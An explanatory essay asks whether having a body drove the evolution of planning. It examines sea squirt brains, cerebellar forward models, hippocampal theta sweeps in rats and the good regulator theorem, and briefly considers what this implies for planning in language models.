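# Embodiment, feedback control and the origins of general planning

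## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Planning means choosing actions by predicting their consequences. People do it when they pick a route across an unfamiliar city, and some other animals appear to do something similar. Why the ability evolved is an open question. One popular answer is that foresight became worth having because animals have bodies and act in a physical world. An animal's movements change what it senses next, the results of a choice may arrive hours later, and a bad choice can kill it. On this view, a system that never faced these conditions had no comparable reason to develop foresight. The usual example is a language model, a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) of existing text.

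The current version of the claim comes from Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*. They argue that living organisms learn how the world works through their own actions, and that the brain circuits that first predicted and controlled movement later became a scaffold for planning, imagination and language. Designers of AI for robots mostly start instead with language, learned from data that others selected for the system, and add action late. Pezzulo and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows which features of the biological route are essential and which are accidents of evolution.

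### Brains for movement

An older version of the idea concerns brains in general. The neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás argued that only multicellular creatures that move actively need a nervous system, since plants do well without one. In *I of the Vortex* (2002), he explains that moving without an internal plan is dangerous, and he suggests walking down an empty hallway with your eyes closed to see how long you can keep them shut. He concluded that prediction is the brain's ultimate function and that thinking is movement turned inward.

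Daniel Wolpert, who studies how the brain controls the body, put it more bluntly in a University of Cambridge announcement: "We have a brain for one reason only," which is movement. He argued that movement is the only way people can affect the world, apart from sweating, so memory and perception matter only because they drive or suppress later movement. His 2011 talk *The real reason for brains* brought this view to millions of people.

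Robotics had its own version of the claim by then. Moravec (1984) wrote in *Mobile Robots* that "intelligence seems to follow from mobility." He reasoned that something that travels keeps meeting new circumstances and can go over a cliff if it makes a wrong move, while a stationary thing's actions tend to have the same effects every time. Moravec (1980), in *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World*, had already used the point to recommend roving robots as the path to human-level AI, and acknowledged that he was arguing by analogy with evolution.

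Proponents of the movement-first view often cite the sea squirt. Its larva, a tadpole about a millimetre long, swims for a few days at most, then glues itself to a rock and spends the rest of its life filtering seawater. As the story is usually told, it then eats its brain because it no longer needs one. Dennett (1991), in *Consciousness Explained*, compared this to getting tenure, and Wolpert tells the same joke. Llinás acknowledged that the adult keeps enough nerve tissue to run its filter, but he concluded from the example that only animals that move have nervous systems.

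The beginning of the story is roughly right, because most of the larva's neurons do die, but the ending is wrong, because the adult also has a brain. A 2005 review by Mackie and Burighel, which the blog post *Sea squirt myths busted* (2008) quotes against the joke, put the adult brain at an order of magnitude larger than the larva's. Most of it grows from cells that the larva holds in reserve, but some larval nerve cells also survive in it. In *Specification and survival of post-metamorphic branchiomeric neurons in a non-vertebrate chordate*, Gigante, Piekarz and colleagues (2024) labelled larval nerve cells with a protein that ultraviolet light turns from green to red, and found red cells in the brain after the animal had settled. In *Spatial transcriptomics of Ciona adult brains reveals functional zonalization*, Zeng, Gyoja and colleagues (2026) mapped gene activity across the adult brain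 and found an outer cortex, divided into regions, around a distinct core.

Adult sea squirts use their brains. They contract their siphons and release eggs and sperm in response to changing light, according to *Transcription Factors of the bHLH Family Delineate Vertebrate Landmarks*. *Contributions from both the brain and the vascular network guide behavior* reports that in a colonial species, each individual's brain grows to between 780 and 900 neurons in four days and then dwindles to nothing, while the rate at which the siphons close rises and falls on nearly the same weekly rhythm. In *The Fox, the Shrew, and You* (2026), the neuroscientist Rogier Mars observes that the adult moves water instead of itself, and that its brain speeds up the flow when food is scarce. So an animal that stays put can have a good reason to keep a brain, though this correction doesn't refute the link between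 brains and muscles.

Even the uncorrected story would not explain planning. Llinás links the two with the word "prediction", which he uses so broadly that it includes blinking just before an insect hits the eye. Such a blink does not require comparing alternatives. Explaining how an animal comes to weigh up routes takes further argument, and it helps to define the extra ability exactly.

### A blocked path to water

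Suppose a goat walks every evening from its pasture down a gully to a waterhole. One evening it finds that a rockfall has closed the gully. The goat has wandered on other days, for other reasons, along a ridge that comes down on the far side of the water.

A reflex ties a response directly to a stimulus. A goat with only reflexes might turn towards the smell of water and away from anything it bumps into. At the rockfall, it would bump into the rocks, turn away, smell water and turn back. With luck, it might eventually get round.

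A habit is a learned response or sequence of actions that an animal performs without considering its outcome at the time. Over hundreds of trips to drink, the goat has learned to go down the slope, left at the dead tree and along the gully, but now the next step of the routine is impossible. The goat can try other actions more or less at random. It may form a new routine along the ridge, but only by making trips over several evenings, because reaching water reinforces the actions that led to it.

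A planning goat turns uphill on the first evening, though it has never reached water by walking along the ridge. It can do this because it has a world model, an internal predictor of how the environment changes when the animal takes a given action. Pezzulo and colleagues define such a model by two components: states of the environment that the animal cannot observe directly, and a transition model, P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. The goat plans by chaining these predictions together, so it can compare whole routes before it takes a step. Researchers call this model-based choice. In model-free choice, an animal or program uses learned values or responses without consulting a world model.

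*General* planning has to work for newly given goals in new situations, without retraining for each, so one clever detour is not enough. If the goat wants salt tomorrow, or a ledge out of reach of dogs, it should be able to use the same knowledge. Suppose it knows 50 landmarks, each with a direct path to four others. It then has 100 paths to remember, whereas separate routines for every start and destination would number 50 × 49, or 2,450. A single rockfall could ruin many of those routines, but a planner would only have to cross out one path. The drawback is that a planner must search its map before choosing a route, while a goat following a habit can set off immediately.

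All three goats have a policy, meaning a rule that maps what an agent has observed, and its goal if it has one, to its next action. The term describes what the agent does in each case, however it arrives at that action. A long enough list of memorised responses could match the planner in every situation on the list. Seeing a goat take the ridge once is therefore weak evidence that it plans, since it might have a second habit or have been lucky. First attempts in situations where no past reward favoured the right choice provide better evidence, and changing the goal as well makes that evidence stronger.

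Planning is also distinct from feedback. In a closed loop, the agent senses the results of each action and uses them to shape the next, as when the goat feels a stone shift and moves its weight. In an open loop, it carries out a fixed sequence without using feedback. A goat that worked out the ridge route and then walked it blindfolded would be carrying out a plan in an open loop. The reflex goat acts in a closed loop without planning. Behaviour may have begun this way. Cisek (2019), in *Resynthesizing behavior through phylogenetic refinement*, describes an early animal that moves at random whenever nutrients run low. Because food is patchy, moving tends to bring the animal somewhere richer, which ends the shortage without the animal having to predict where the food is.

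### Four ingredients of embodiment

Embodiment, having a body that senses and acts in the physical world, combines several conditions, any of which might be the one that favours planning. Four seem worth separating, and a goat looking for water faces all of them. First, it gets feedback from its own actions, since what it sees next depends on where it has just stepped. Second, consequences can be delayed, as when turning uphill leads to water only after an hour's walk. Third, errors can be harmful or irreversible, as on a ledge. Fourth, the goat has to deal with physical dynamics, the momentum, friction and gravity of a world that keeps moving while it decides what to do.

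Wild animals have all four at once, so it is hard to tell from animals alone which one matters. Other systems have only some of them.

| System | Feedback from own actions | Delayed consequences | Costly or irreversible errors | Physical dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wild goat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Room thermostat | Yes | Slight | Rarely | Yes |
| Chess program playing practice games | Yes, through the opponent's reply | Yes, over many moves | No, it can start another game | No |
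| Simulated robot with resets | Yes | Yes | No, the software stands it up again | Approximate |
| Plant releasing seeds on the wind | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Controlling a physical system by feedback can require very little. A thermostat needs only a rule that switches the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21. Chess programs are harder to reconcile with the claim, because they look many moves ahead without physical dynamics or danger. Wolpert used to point out that computers could beat grandmasters while no robot could handle a chess piece as deftly as a six-year-old. He meant it to show how hard movement is, but it also shows that a system can plan without bodily skill. However, programmers wrote the look-ahead into the classic programs by hand, which leaves open whether it would have arisen by itself, and a program that can only try to win at chess is far from general planning.

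If the simulated robot is reset after each fall, it can fall ten thousand times and end up with an excellent habit. Foresight has a clear advantage over trial and error when errors do serious harm, but resets undo the harm. Removing danger from training might therefore remove much of the reason to plan, even with feedback, delay and physics still present. This is a conjecture, but an experimenter can test it by removing one of these ingredients at a time, which nobody can do with the history of life.

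### Three readings of "driver"

The claim that embodiment is the driver of planning could mean that it caused planning to evolve in animals, that it is necessary for planning, or that it is sufficient. The first could be true without the other two. For example, famine may have driven people to store grain, even though people who have never gone hungry also store it and many hungry people never have.

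The historical claim would be weaker if planning ability across species correlated more closely with something else, such as the size of social groups, than with the demands of acting in a physical world. It would also be weaker if simulated animals evolving under those demands did just as well with habits as with planning. Mars proposes something of a rival theory, that the brain is a foraging device which evolved to obtain energy-rich food scattered across space and time. This fits the adult sea squirt better than a theory based on movement does. The two ideas are hard to distinguish in practice, because most animals forage by moving.

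The necessity claim would be false if a system could plan for new goals without ever having been exposed to the ingredient said to be necessary. Exposure can be indirect, so this condition needs careful definition. A person who has been unable to move since birth still inherits a brain from ancestors who moved. If that person can plan, then an individual can plan without ever having moved, but their ancestors may still have needed to move for the ability to evolve. A language model has no such ancestors, but it learns from text written by people with bodies.

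The claim that embodiment is sufficient for planning already looks doubtful. The sea squirt larva must deal with feedback, delay, danger and physics, yet according to *Parallel visual circuitry in a basal chordate* it has only about 170 neurons and a handful of responses: it swims upward, steers by light, and reacts to shadow and touch. None of these requires planning. The roundworm *C. elegans*, with fewer than 400 neurons, looks similar. Pezzulo and colleagues report that a largely preset system for sequencing movements accounts for most of the variation in its neural activity. Even when a worm is held still, recordings from 109 of its neurons show the patterns for crawling forward, reversing and turning. Embodiment may be sufficient once an animal has a large enough brain and senses that reach far enough, but then brain size and long-range senses are also part of the explanation.

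The choice between these readings affects a common argument about AI. People who expect trained networks to develop general planning often cite humans as the precedent. They argue that evolution selected only for survival and reproduction and still produced creatures that plan, so training that selects only for low error might do the same. The essay *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* describes humans as the standard example of "mesa-optimization", in which one optimizing process produces a system that itself searches for solutions. It also points out that the comparison leaves out a pressure on evolution, whose designs had to pass through a small genome. This favours compact procedures, and current network training has no such bottleneck. Embodiment may be another missing pressure. If acting in a physical world is what made planning useful to animals, and text prediction involves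 no such acting, then the human precedent lends less support to planning in networks trained only on text. Some other pressure in training could still produce planning if embodiment was merely the historical cause, but if embodiment is necessary, the precedent supports planning only in networks that also learn by acting.

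## From steering a body to imagining actions

If embodiment gave rise to planning, then brain circuits that moved bodies must at some point have begun to evaluate actions in advance. The most developed account of how this happened starts with the fact that nerves are slow, so an animal always controls its body with slightly outdated information. Prediction makes up for the delay, and on this account animals later reused the same predictions to imagine actions they had not taken.

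### Steering with old information

Reaching for a cup works as a feedback loop. The eyes and the sensors in the muscles signal where the hand is, and the brain compares this with where the cup is and sends the muscles a command that depends on the gap. The hand moves and the loop repeats from its new position. But the signals from the senses arrive late. According to *The Cerebro-Cerebellum as a Locus of Forward Model* (2020), nerve conduction alone takes about 10 milliseconds in a shrew and 100 in an elephant. *Disruption of State Estimation in the Human Lateral Cerebellum* (Miall, Christensen and colleagues, 2007) puts the whole delay at 100 to 300 milliseconds when people correct a movement by eye.

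Suppose the cup is 20 cm away, and every tenth of a second the brain orders a movement that covers half of the reported gap. If reports were instant, the hand would get to 10 cm, then 15, then 17.5, and would settle at the cup without passing it. Now make each report 200 milliseconds old. With x for the hand's position in centimetres and t counting tenths of a second, the rule becomes

x(t+1) = x(t) + ½ × [20 − x(t−2)]

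The left half of the table shows what happens.

| Time (ms) | Reported position, no prediction | True position, no prediction | Reported position, with prediction | True position, with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 200 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 15 |
| 300 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 17.5 |
| 400 | 20 | 35 | 15 | 18.8 |
| 500 | 30 | 35 | 17.5 | 19.4 |
| 600 | 35 | 30 | 18.8 | 19.7 |
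| 800 | 30 | 15 | 19.7 | 19.9 |
| 1,000 | 15 | 8.8 | 19.9 | 20.0 |

At 200 milliseconds the hand is at the cup, but the latest signal still places it at the start, so the brain commands another 10 cm of movement. The hand overshoots by 15 cm, reverses, and after one second is less than 9 cm from where it began. These swings slowly shrink, but with a delay of 300 milliseconds they would grow, first to 25 cm beyond the cup and then to 30 cm short of it. A real arm has mass and springy muscles, which this calculation ignores, but the same kind of oscillation occurs in any fast feedback loop with a delayed signal.

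One way to avoid overshooting is to make small corrections. If each command covers only a tenth of the reported gap, the hand never overshoots, but after a second it is still 5 cm short. So an animal needs prediction to cope with delay only when it also has to move quickly.

The faster solution is a forward model, a short-range world model that predicts the sensory result of a motor command. It uses a copy of each command sent to the muscles, called an efference copy. At 200 milliseconds the reported position is still zero, but the brain has since ordered movements of 10 cm and then 5 cm. Adding these copied commands to the reported position gives 15 cm, the hand's actual position, so the brain orders half of the remaining 5 cm. The hand now moves just as it would with no delay.

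The model doesn't have to be perfect. If the arm is carrying something heavy and moves only 8 cm when commanded to move 10, the senses report the true distance at 300 milliseconds, and it replaces the predicted one. Engineers call this a Smith predictor. *A computational scheme for internal models not requiring precise system parameters* explains that the predictor delays a copy of its prediction by the same amount as the sensory report. Subtracting one from the other leaves only the model's error to correct, which is zero when the model is right.

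### Catching the brain 138 milliseconds behind

Miall and colleagues looked for such a predictor in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. Volunteers lifted a finger from a key and swept it slowly to the right, wearing goggles that blocked their view as soon as they moved. After 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, a sound cued them to point quickly at a target they had just seen, up and to the left. On a random half of the trials, before the reach began, the experimenters delivered three magnetic pulses over the right side of the cerebellum, which helps control the right hand.

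In 32 people, the pulses turned the start of the reach by about 5 degrees on average and made the final error 24 per cent larger. People reached as if the hand were still about 4 cm further left, where it had been 138 milliseconds earlier. In another group, who swept the hand leftwards, the error reversed and corresponded to nearly the same lag, 134 milliseconds. When people held the hand still, so that old information about its position was still correct, the error shrank to the level produced by stimulating other places. Startling noises made people react faster but did not turn the reach. This is good evidence that the cerebellum helps keep the brain's estimate of where the hand is up to date.

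*Cerebellar patients have intact feedback control* found a compatible result by fitting mathematical models to people's reaching movements. Healthy people's movements matched a controller with a Smith predictor, while those of patients with cerebellar damage matched a controller without one.

Forward models may have first evolved to cancel sensations caused by an animal's own movement, rather than to deal with delay. A swimming fish disturbs the water, and its pressure sensors pick up the disturbance. Cisek (2022), in *Evolution of behavioural control from chordates to primates*, traces the cerebellum back to neurons that cancelled signals shared by many pressure receptors. These circuits came to use efference copies to subtract the effects of the fish's own motion, which made it more sensitive to other signals. People do something similar. *Brief Temporal Perturbations in Somatosensory Reafference*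 reviews evidence that a touch on the left hand feels weaker when it comes from your own right hand.

On either account, feedback from its own actions gave an animal a reason to predict what its commands would do. But the delays in this feedback are tiny. Handling delayed feedback about the hand is a different problem from predicting a delayed consequence, such as reaching water an hour after turning uphill, and solving one does not automatically solve the other.

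### Imagination as movement held back

A forward model can run on motor commands that never reach the muscles. The philosopher Rick Grush bases a theory of imagination on this in *The emulation theory of representation* (2004). He argues that the brain constructs models of the body and its surroundings, which he calls emulators. While an animal moves, its emulators receive copies of the motor commands and predict the resulting sensory input. If the brain disengages the muscles but keeps sending the copies, the emulators still produce the sensations that the movement would have caused. Grush thinks this is what happens when someone imagines a movement, and he extends the idea to visual imagery.

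He took part of the mathematics from the Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a prediction with a noisy measurement:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K sets how much weight the measurement gets. In this simple case it lies between 0 and 1, and it should be high in good light and low in near-darkness. If the forward model predicts that the hand is at 15 cm and vision places it at 17 cm, then with K at 0.5 the estimate is 16 cm. With K at 0, the estimate is just the prediction, and the next prediction starts from it. Imagining a movement amounts to running the filter with K at 0 and the muscles switched off.

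Germund Hesslow proposed a similar but simpler mechanism in *Conscious thought as simulation of behaviour and perception* (2002). He assumes that the brain can activate its motor areas as in a real action while suppressing the movement, and can activate its sensory areas from within, much as in real perception. He also assumes that an action can evoke the perception that normally follows it, even if the animal suppresses the action. Together, these assumptions produce a chain in which a suppressed step forward evokes the view from one step further on, and that view prompts the next suppressed step. Hesslow relies on learned associations between actions and what usually follows them, rather than on a model of the body and the world like Grush's.

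*Redundancy in the nervous system* (2004), a commentary on Grush's article, argued that his assumptions make such models biologically infeasible because of how the human body produces movement. The magnetic stimulation results make it hard to dismiss prediction altogether, but those results concern the current position of a moving hand, which is very different from imagining a route.

A more important gap for planning is that neither theory distinguishes a plan from a daydream. Both explain how one imagined step can lead to another, but neither explains what keeps the sequence useful or why it would ever return to the fork and try the other branch.

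### Actions that compete

Cisek starts with the choice between branches. He describes all behaviour as a set of negative feedback loops, each of which tends to remove the conditions that set it off. A hungry animal eats if food is nearby, which reduces its hunger and uses up the food. It searches if there is no food, and flees if there is a predator. The loops have to interact, since an animal fleeing a predator should stop grazing. In this account, the history of the nervous system is largely one of extending such control further into the world.

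Within each loop, the animal still has to choose a movement. Cisek uses the psychologist James Gibson's word "affordances" for the actions that an animal's surroundings make possible, such as running through a gap or grasping a fruit. The brain specifies several of these at once, and they compete. How they should compete depends on the animal's goal. A fish chasing two shrimp has to settle on one, because swimming between them catches neither. Researchers have found circuits suited to this in lampreys, zebrafish and birds, where cells for different directions inhibit one another until only those for one direction remain active. A fish fleeing several dangers does better to average the escape directions, which requires a different circuit.

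Pezzulo and colleagues describe partly separate circuits in primates that prepare actions such as reaching, climbing and feeding. One visual pathway mainly supplies the details of possible movements, while another, along with frontal areas, supplies the information used to choose among them.

So far, each option has been an action the animal could take immediately. Pezzulo and colleagues, including Cisek, extend the competition to actions that are not possible yet. A monkey walks out along a branch to bring a fruit within reach, and a boxer steps closer to an opponent to make a jab possible. The first move is valuable only because it makes the second possible. The goat that turns uphill, away from the smell of water, does the same on a larger scale.

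I find this the most plausible part of the account, because it requires no sudden leap from movement to thought.

But the monkey could also walk along the branch out of habit, if doing so has often led to fruit. To find out whether animals evaluate future possibilities, researchers have had to record their brain activity while they choose.

### Sweeps through the maze

Most of these recordings come from the hippocampus, whose early form, in Cisek's reconstruction, guided long-range searching for food. Many of its neurons, called place cells, fire when the animal is at a particular spot. Once researchers have matched enough cells to their spots, they can infer a location from the firing, and sometimes that location is not where the animal is.

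In 2007 Adam Johnson and David Redish recorded neural activity from rats in a maze with a series of T-shaped junctions. Rats sometimes pause at a junction and look back and forth. Effortless Incitement's *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal* (2008) reports that during these pauses, the location decoded from the neural activity ran ahead of the rat and down the available paths within a few tenths of a second. It looked very much as if the rat was imagining its options.

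In *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019) found far more regular sweeps. The activity switched between two upcoming paths at 8 hertz, in time with a brain rhythm called theta, so it represented each path for about an eighth of a second. This regularity is some evidence against the idea that the rat is deliberating, since deliberation ought to come and go. The sweeps also didn't predict which way the rat would turn.

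The rhythm may have a simpler source than planning. Vollan, Gardner and colleagues (2025), in *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space*, reported sweeps that alternate between left and right in the entorhinal cortex, a major input to the hippocampus, and suggested that they sample the surrounding space without relying on past experience. Nakano, Barry and Clopath (2026), in *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences*, showed how this alternation could be mistaken for planning. They simulated sweeps that pointed 20 degrees to the left of the animal's heading, then 20 degrees to the right, regardless of the maze's walls. The standard decoding method can only return positions on the track, so it decoded these as a sweep down the left arm followed by one down the right.

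In recordings from a real rat, the alternation also occurred when the rat had little or nothing to decide, both on return trips, when the rules always required a turn into the central arm, and at corners with only one way on. Entorhinal cells fired roughly 35 milliseconds before the matching hippocampal cells. The recordings covered 287 hippocampal cells and 681 in and around the entorhinal cortex, but all came from a single animal. Nakano and colleagues propose a test with an F-shaped maze, which has both arms on the same side. If the sweeps still alternated between the arms, a fixed left-right swing could not explain them.

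The strongest evidence for planning comes from *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2026), which analysed five rats in a maze of platforms that experimenters can raise. A rat waits on one platform for about ten seconds until two neighbouring ones rise, steps onto one of them, and repeats this until it reaches an unmarked goal. It often has to move sideways or even away from the goal, so the researchers could distinguish the direction of the goal from the direction of travel.

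They decoded 137,651 sweeps from about 105 place cells per rat. The sweeps pointed towards the remembered goal more consistently than they followed the rat's movement or head direction. When the experimenters moved the goal, the sweeps shifted towards the new one. In the five seconds before a choice, the sweeps lined up more closely with the goal if the rat was about to choose correctly, even after the researchers controlled for distance.

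A fixed left-right swing cannot account for that. Yu and colleagues conclude that the sweeps support planning, but their results do not show a search through possible routes. The sweeps head for the goal even when no direct path is available, and their direction had no significant relation to the rat's next movement. The correct choice in this maze is the platform nearer the goal, so a rat that knew the direction of the goal could do well by stepping onto whichever platform lay closest to that line. It would need a map and a goal, but it would not have to compare sequences of moves. A blocked gully would be a harder test, because the direct line to the goal runs into the rocks.

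### Remembering, practising or planning

When rats stop moving, their place cells sometimes fire in longer sequences, which researchers call replay because many of them retrace earlier journeys. Yu and colleagues found 537 of these events on the platforms. They also tended to run towards the goal, although the rats had not been able to walk there directly, so replay doesn't only repeat recent trips. In a review, Olafsdottir and colleagues found support for two roles, preserving memories and guiding decisions, and they suggest that replay switches between them depending on the task.

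Even replay that improves decisions may not be planning. If a resting rat's brain replays a route that ended in food, it could raise the learned value of every turn along the way. The brain would then have used a world model to train a habit, which the rat could follow on its next trip without looking ahead.

Experiments that interfere with the hippocampus do not settle the matter. Bett, Allison and colleagues (2012), in *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making*, found that rats with hippocampal damage chose less accurately in a task where the rewarded place kept changing, but such damage disrupts memory for places as well as any sweeps. Nakano and colleagues cite a more selective experiment by Quirk and colleagues, who disturbed the medial septum, a region that helps to generate theta. The rats performed worse when this was done on their return journey, but not when it was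 done as they ran up to the choice. This result fits a role for theta sweeps in storing memories. If the sweeps helped the rats by planning at the junction, the opposite result would be more likely.

How sweeps change with practice is also hard to interpret. *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error* (Pezzulo, Cartoni and colleagues, 2016) reports that forward sweeps at junctions appear early in learning and fade as the choice becomes habitual, as they should if they reflect planning. In Yu's rats, the pull towards the goal grew during a session, although the animals were already experts. Both could be true, because the platforms offer a different pair of options at each step, so a habit is less likely to form.

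Together, the recordings are good evidence that rats represent places they are not in and goals they have not reached. But none of them shows a rat imagining two routes to their ends, comparing the outcomes and acting on the better one.

### Maps of pitch, value and people

The entorhinal cortex also contains grid cells, each of which fires at many points that form a hexagonal pattern across the floor. Pezzulo and colleagues review evidence that this system represents more than places. In one experiment, rats pressed a lever to start a sound whose pitch changed over time, and had to let go when the pitch reached a target. The kinds of cells that mark places or form grids during navigation fired at particular pitches.

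In another experiment, a macaque chose between pictures that stood for rewards of different sizes and probabilities. Size and probability can serve as the two axes of a map, so comparing two pictures is like travelling across the map in some direction. A hexagonal grid looks the same every 60 degrees, so brain activity that rises and falls six times as this direction turns through a full circle is a sign of a grid-like code. The macaque's brain activity showed this pattern, as did brain scans of people making inferences about fictional characters who differed in competence and popularity.

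These results matter because general planning must handle goals that are not places. If thinking about options is a kind of internal navigation, as Pezzulo and colleagues suggest, an animal that evolved to navigate could have reused the same circuits for other problems. The likely order of events supports this idea, since the forerunner of the hippocampus was apparently guiding early vertebrates long before humans made social judgments such as ranking people by popularity.

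However, a shared code is weaker evidence of shared origins than it may seem, because a hexagonal grid might just be an efficient way to represent any two continuous quantities. If so, a system that never moved could develop one too. Pezzulo and colleagues acknowledge that active and passive learning may converge on similar representations of space. Also, placing someone on a map of competence and popularity does not tell you how to act toward them.

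### How far a reach is from a route

Motor circuits can run offline without any sign that the animal is planning. In the worm *C. elegans*, neurons keep producing crawling patterns while the animal is held still. Pezzulo and colleagues describe this activity as a minimal model of the worm's own repertoire of actions, containing little about the outside world. The activity resembles Hesslow's suppressed actions, but nothing in it suggests that the worm predicts where a turn would take it or compares turning with reversing.

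Even with a proper forward model, an animal would struggle to imagine a long journey one short prediction at a time. The cerebellum's predictions in the reaching experiment spanned about 138 milliseconds, and an hour's walk along the ridge contains some 26,000 intervals of that length. If a goat chained that many predictions together, and each had a 99.99 per cent chance of being right, the whole chain would be right only about 7 per cent of the time. During a real movement, fresh reports from the senses keep correcting the errors, but in imagination K is 0, so the errors accumulate.

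To plan further ahead, an animal therefore needs a model with much bigger steps than the one it uses for reaching. A step might be "follow the ridge to the far end", which leaves out where each hoof goes. The hippocampus seems better suited to this than the cerebellum. In Cisek's reconstruction, the cerebellum grew out of circuits that filtered out sensations caused by an animal's own movements, and the hippocampus grew out of circuits that sent the animal elsewhere to look for food. If that is right, planning may have evolved more from the control of foraging than from the control of limbs. The popular story, in which skilled movement gradually turned into thought, does not distinguish these two kinds of control.

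Bigger steps also require knowledge beyond what an animal needs for its daily routine. The goat can consider a detour along the ridge only because it once wandered there for other reasons. Pezzulo and colleagues describe brain systems that regulate this sort of exploration, partly through noradrenaline, which raises alertness and speeds up learning when there is something to find out.

During a reach, a forward model only has to process the command on its way to the muscles. To compare alternatives, a planner has to try out commands it may never send, keep their results separate and score them. Three options at each of ten junctions make 59,049 possible routes, so the planner also needs a way to ignore most of them. Competition between affordances could score a handful of options, but that would not explain how the brain finds the right handful.

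Finally, a reaching movement starts with a given target, whereas a general planner must be able to adopt new goals. Feedback loops for hunger, thirst and danger provide only a few goals, and they mostly respond to needs that have already arisen. Pezzulo and colleagues point to a brain system that predicts the body's future needs and prepares for them, through responses that range from sweating to buying an umbrella. Sweating needs only a reflex, but someone who buys an umbrella on a dry day is acting on a need they can't yet sense, and has to work out which actions would meet it.

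## When many-step goals require a world model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks saw embodiment as a reason to think that an agent doesn't need a model of the world. In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), he argued that the world is its own best model. A robot that keeps sensing and acting can look at its surroundings when it needs to know something, so it doesn't need to store a copy of them.

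Valentino Braitenberg's toy vehicles of the 1980s show how far a machine can get without a world model. One has two light sensors, each of which drives the wheel on the opposite side. If a lamp stands to the left, the left sensor gets more light, the right wheel spins faster and the vehicle turns left. It will follow a moving lamp around a room without anything resembling a map inside it. But *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes Brooks complaining that critics read him as rejecting all representation. He described traditional AI as expecting an objective model of the world that tracks each separate object over time.

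But looking at the world only reveals what is there now. The goat at the rockfall can't find out where the ridge leads by looking at the rocks. Whether an agent needs a model therefore depends on what it has to achieve, and there have been several attempts to prove which goals require one.

### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, published twenty years before Brooks's work, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to prove that successfully controlling a system requires a model of it. They concluded that the brain must learn by forming models of its environment if it is to keep its owner alive efficiently. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* reports that the paper has been cited more than 1,700 times and that people still dispute whether it proves what its title claims.

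In the proof, a system is in some state, a regulator takes an action, and the two together fix an outcome. One of their examples is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The bird's flight varies, the hunter's aim varies with it, and the shot hits or misses. Conant and Ashby measured success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is low when the outcomes are predictable:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

If half the shots hit, the entropy is 1 bit. If nine in ten hit, it is 0.47 bits. If they all hit or all miss, it is zero, so low entropy means the results are consistent, not that the shots are accurate.

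If the regulator sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another in the same state of the system, it could lower the entropy by always producing whichever of the two is more common overall. The best regulator therefore produces a single outcome in each state. If several actions lead to that outcome, the regulator can drop all but one of them without raising the entropy. The result is a rule that assigns one action to each state, which is what Conant and Ashby meant by a model. They conceded that other regulators could do equally well without being models, but dismissed them as unnecessarily complex.

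In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) suggests that the theorem's original paper may have "the most misleading title and summary" of any he has seen in mathematics. The "model" in the theorem is just a rule from states to actions, which is a policy. The proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so a device that copied its input to its output, or did the same thing in every state, could count as a model. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* removes the assumption that the state and the action fully determine the outcome, but its notion of a model is no richer.

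In Wentworth's repair, the regulator receives information in two parts. It first learns something about the system and decides what to store. Later it learns which task it faces and has to act on what it stored. Suppose the goat can see from a hilltop each morning whether two gullies are open, one leading to water and the other to salt. It can forget about the salt gully if it only ever wants water, but it has to remember both if it might want either by evening.

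Wentworth proves that, under three conditions, the regulator must store exactly the probabilities of the system's possible states, given what it has observed. Its decisions must be optimal, it must store as little as possible, and the later tasks must be varied enough that any two different sets of probabilities call for different actions in at least one task. No animal meets such strict conditions. Still, this is the first result here in which an agent must keep a real model, and it must do so because it doesn't know in advance which goal will matter.

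### Models too small to plan with

Conant and Ashby considered feedback control inferior because an error has to occur before the controller can correct it. They preferred regulation that responds to the cause of a disturbance. When icy air blows over a cow, its skin senses the cold and its body produces more heat, so its blood temperature rises without falling first. A reflex is enough to explain how the cow prepares for a drop in temperature that has not happened yet.

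Control theory has a more exact result about feedback, the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham published in 1976. In its usual form, it applies to a controller that has to cancel a certain kind of disturbance completely, even if the engineer's description of the system is slightly wrong. Such a controller must contain something that can generate the same kind of signal as the disturbance.

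If a room loses 500 watts through a window, a heater that gives 250 watts for each degree below the target will leave the room two degrees too cold, because it runs only while there is an error. If the controller also keeps a running total of past errors, the total can hold the heater at 500 watts after the error has gone. The running total works as a model of a constant disturbance. To cancel a disturbance that rises and falls every 24 hours, the controller would need an internal oscillator with the same period. The running total and the oscillator are real models, but they are tiny and contain nothing about actions the controller has not taken.

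Both theorems rest on assumptions that make them hard to apply to animals and robots. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) drops nearly all of them. It considers any agent that senses and acts on its surroundings in discrete steps without randomness, and calls the agent a good regulator if, from some set of starting conditions, the agent and its environment stay within acceptable limits forever. The limits can apply to the environment, such as the temperature of a room, or to the agent's own body.

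"A 'Good Regulator Theorem' for Embodied Agents" proves that an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment. For each internal state of the agent, the belief is the set of environmental states that can occur alongside it while regulation is working. For example, if a thermostat switches the heating off above 21 degrees, an observer can interpret it as believing, whenever the heating is on, that the room is no warmer than about 21 degrees. These beliefs change consistently as new sensory input comes in, much as a person's would when ruling out possibilities.

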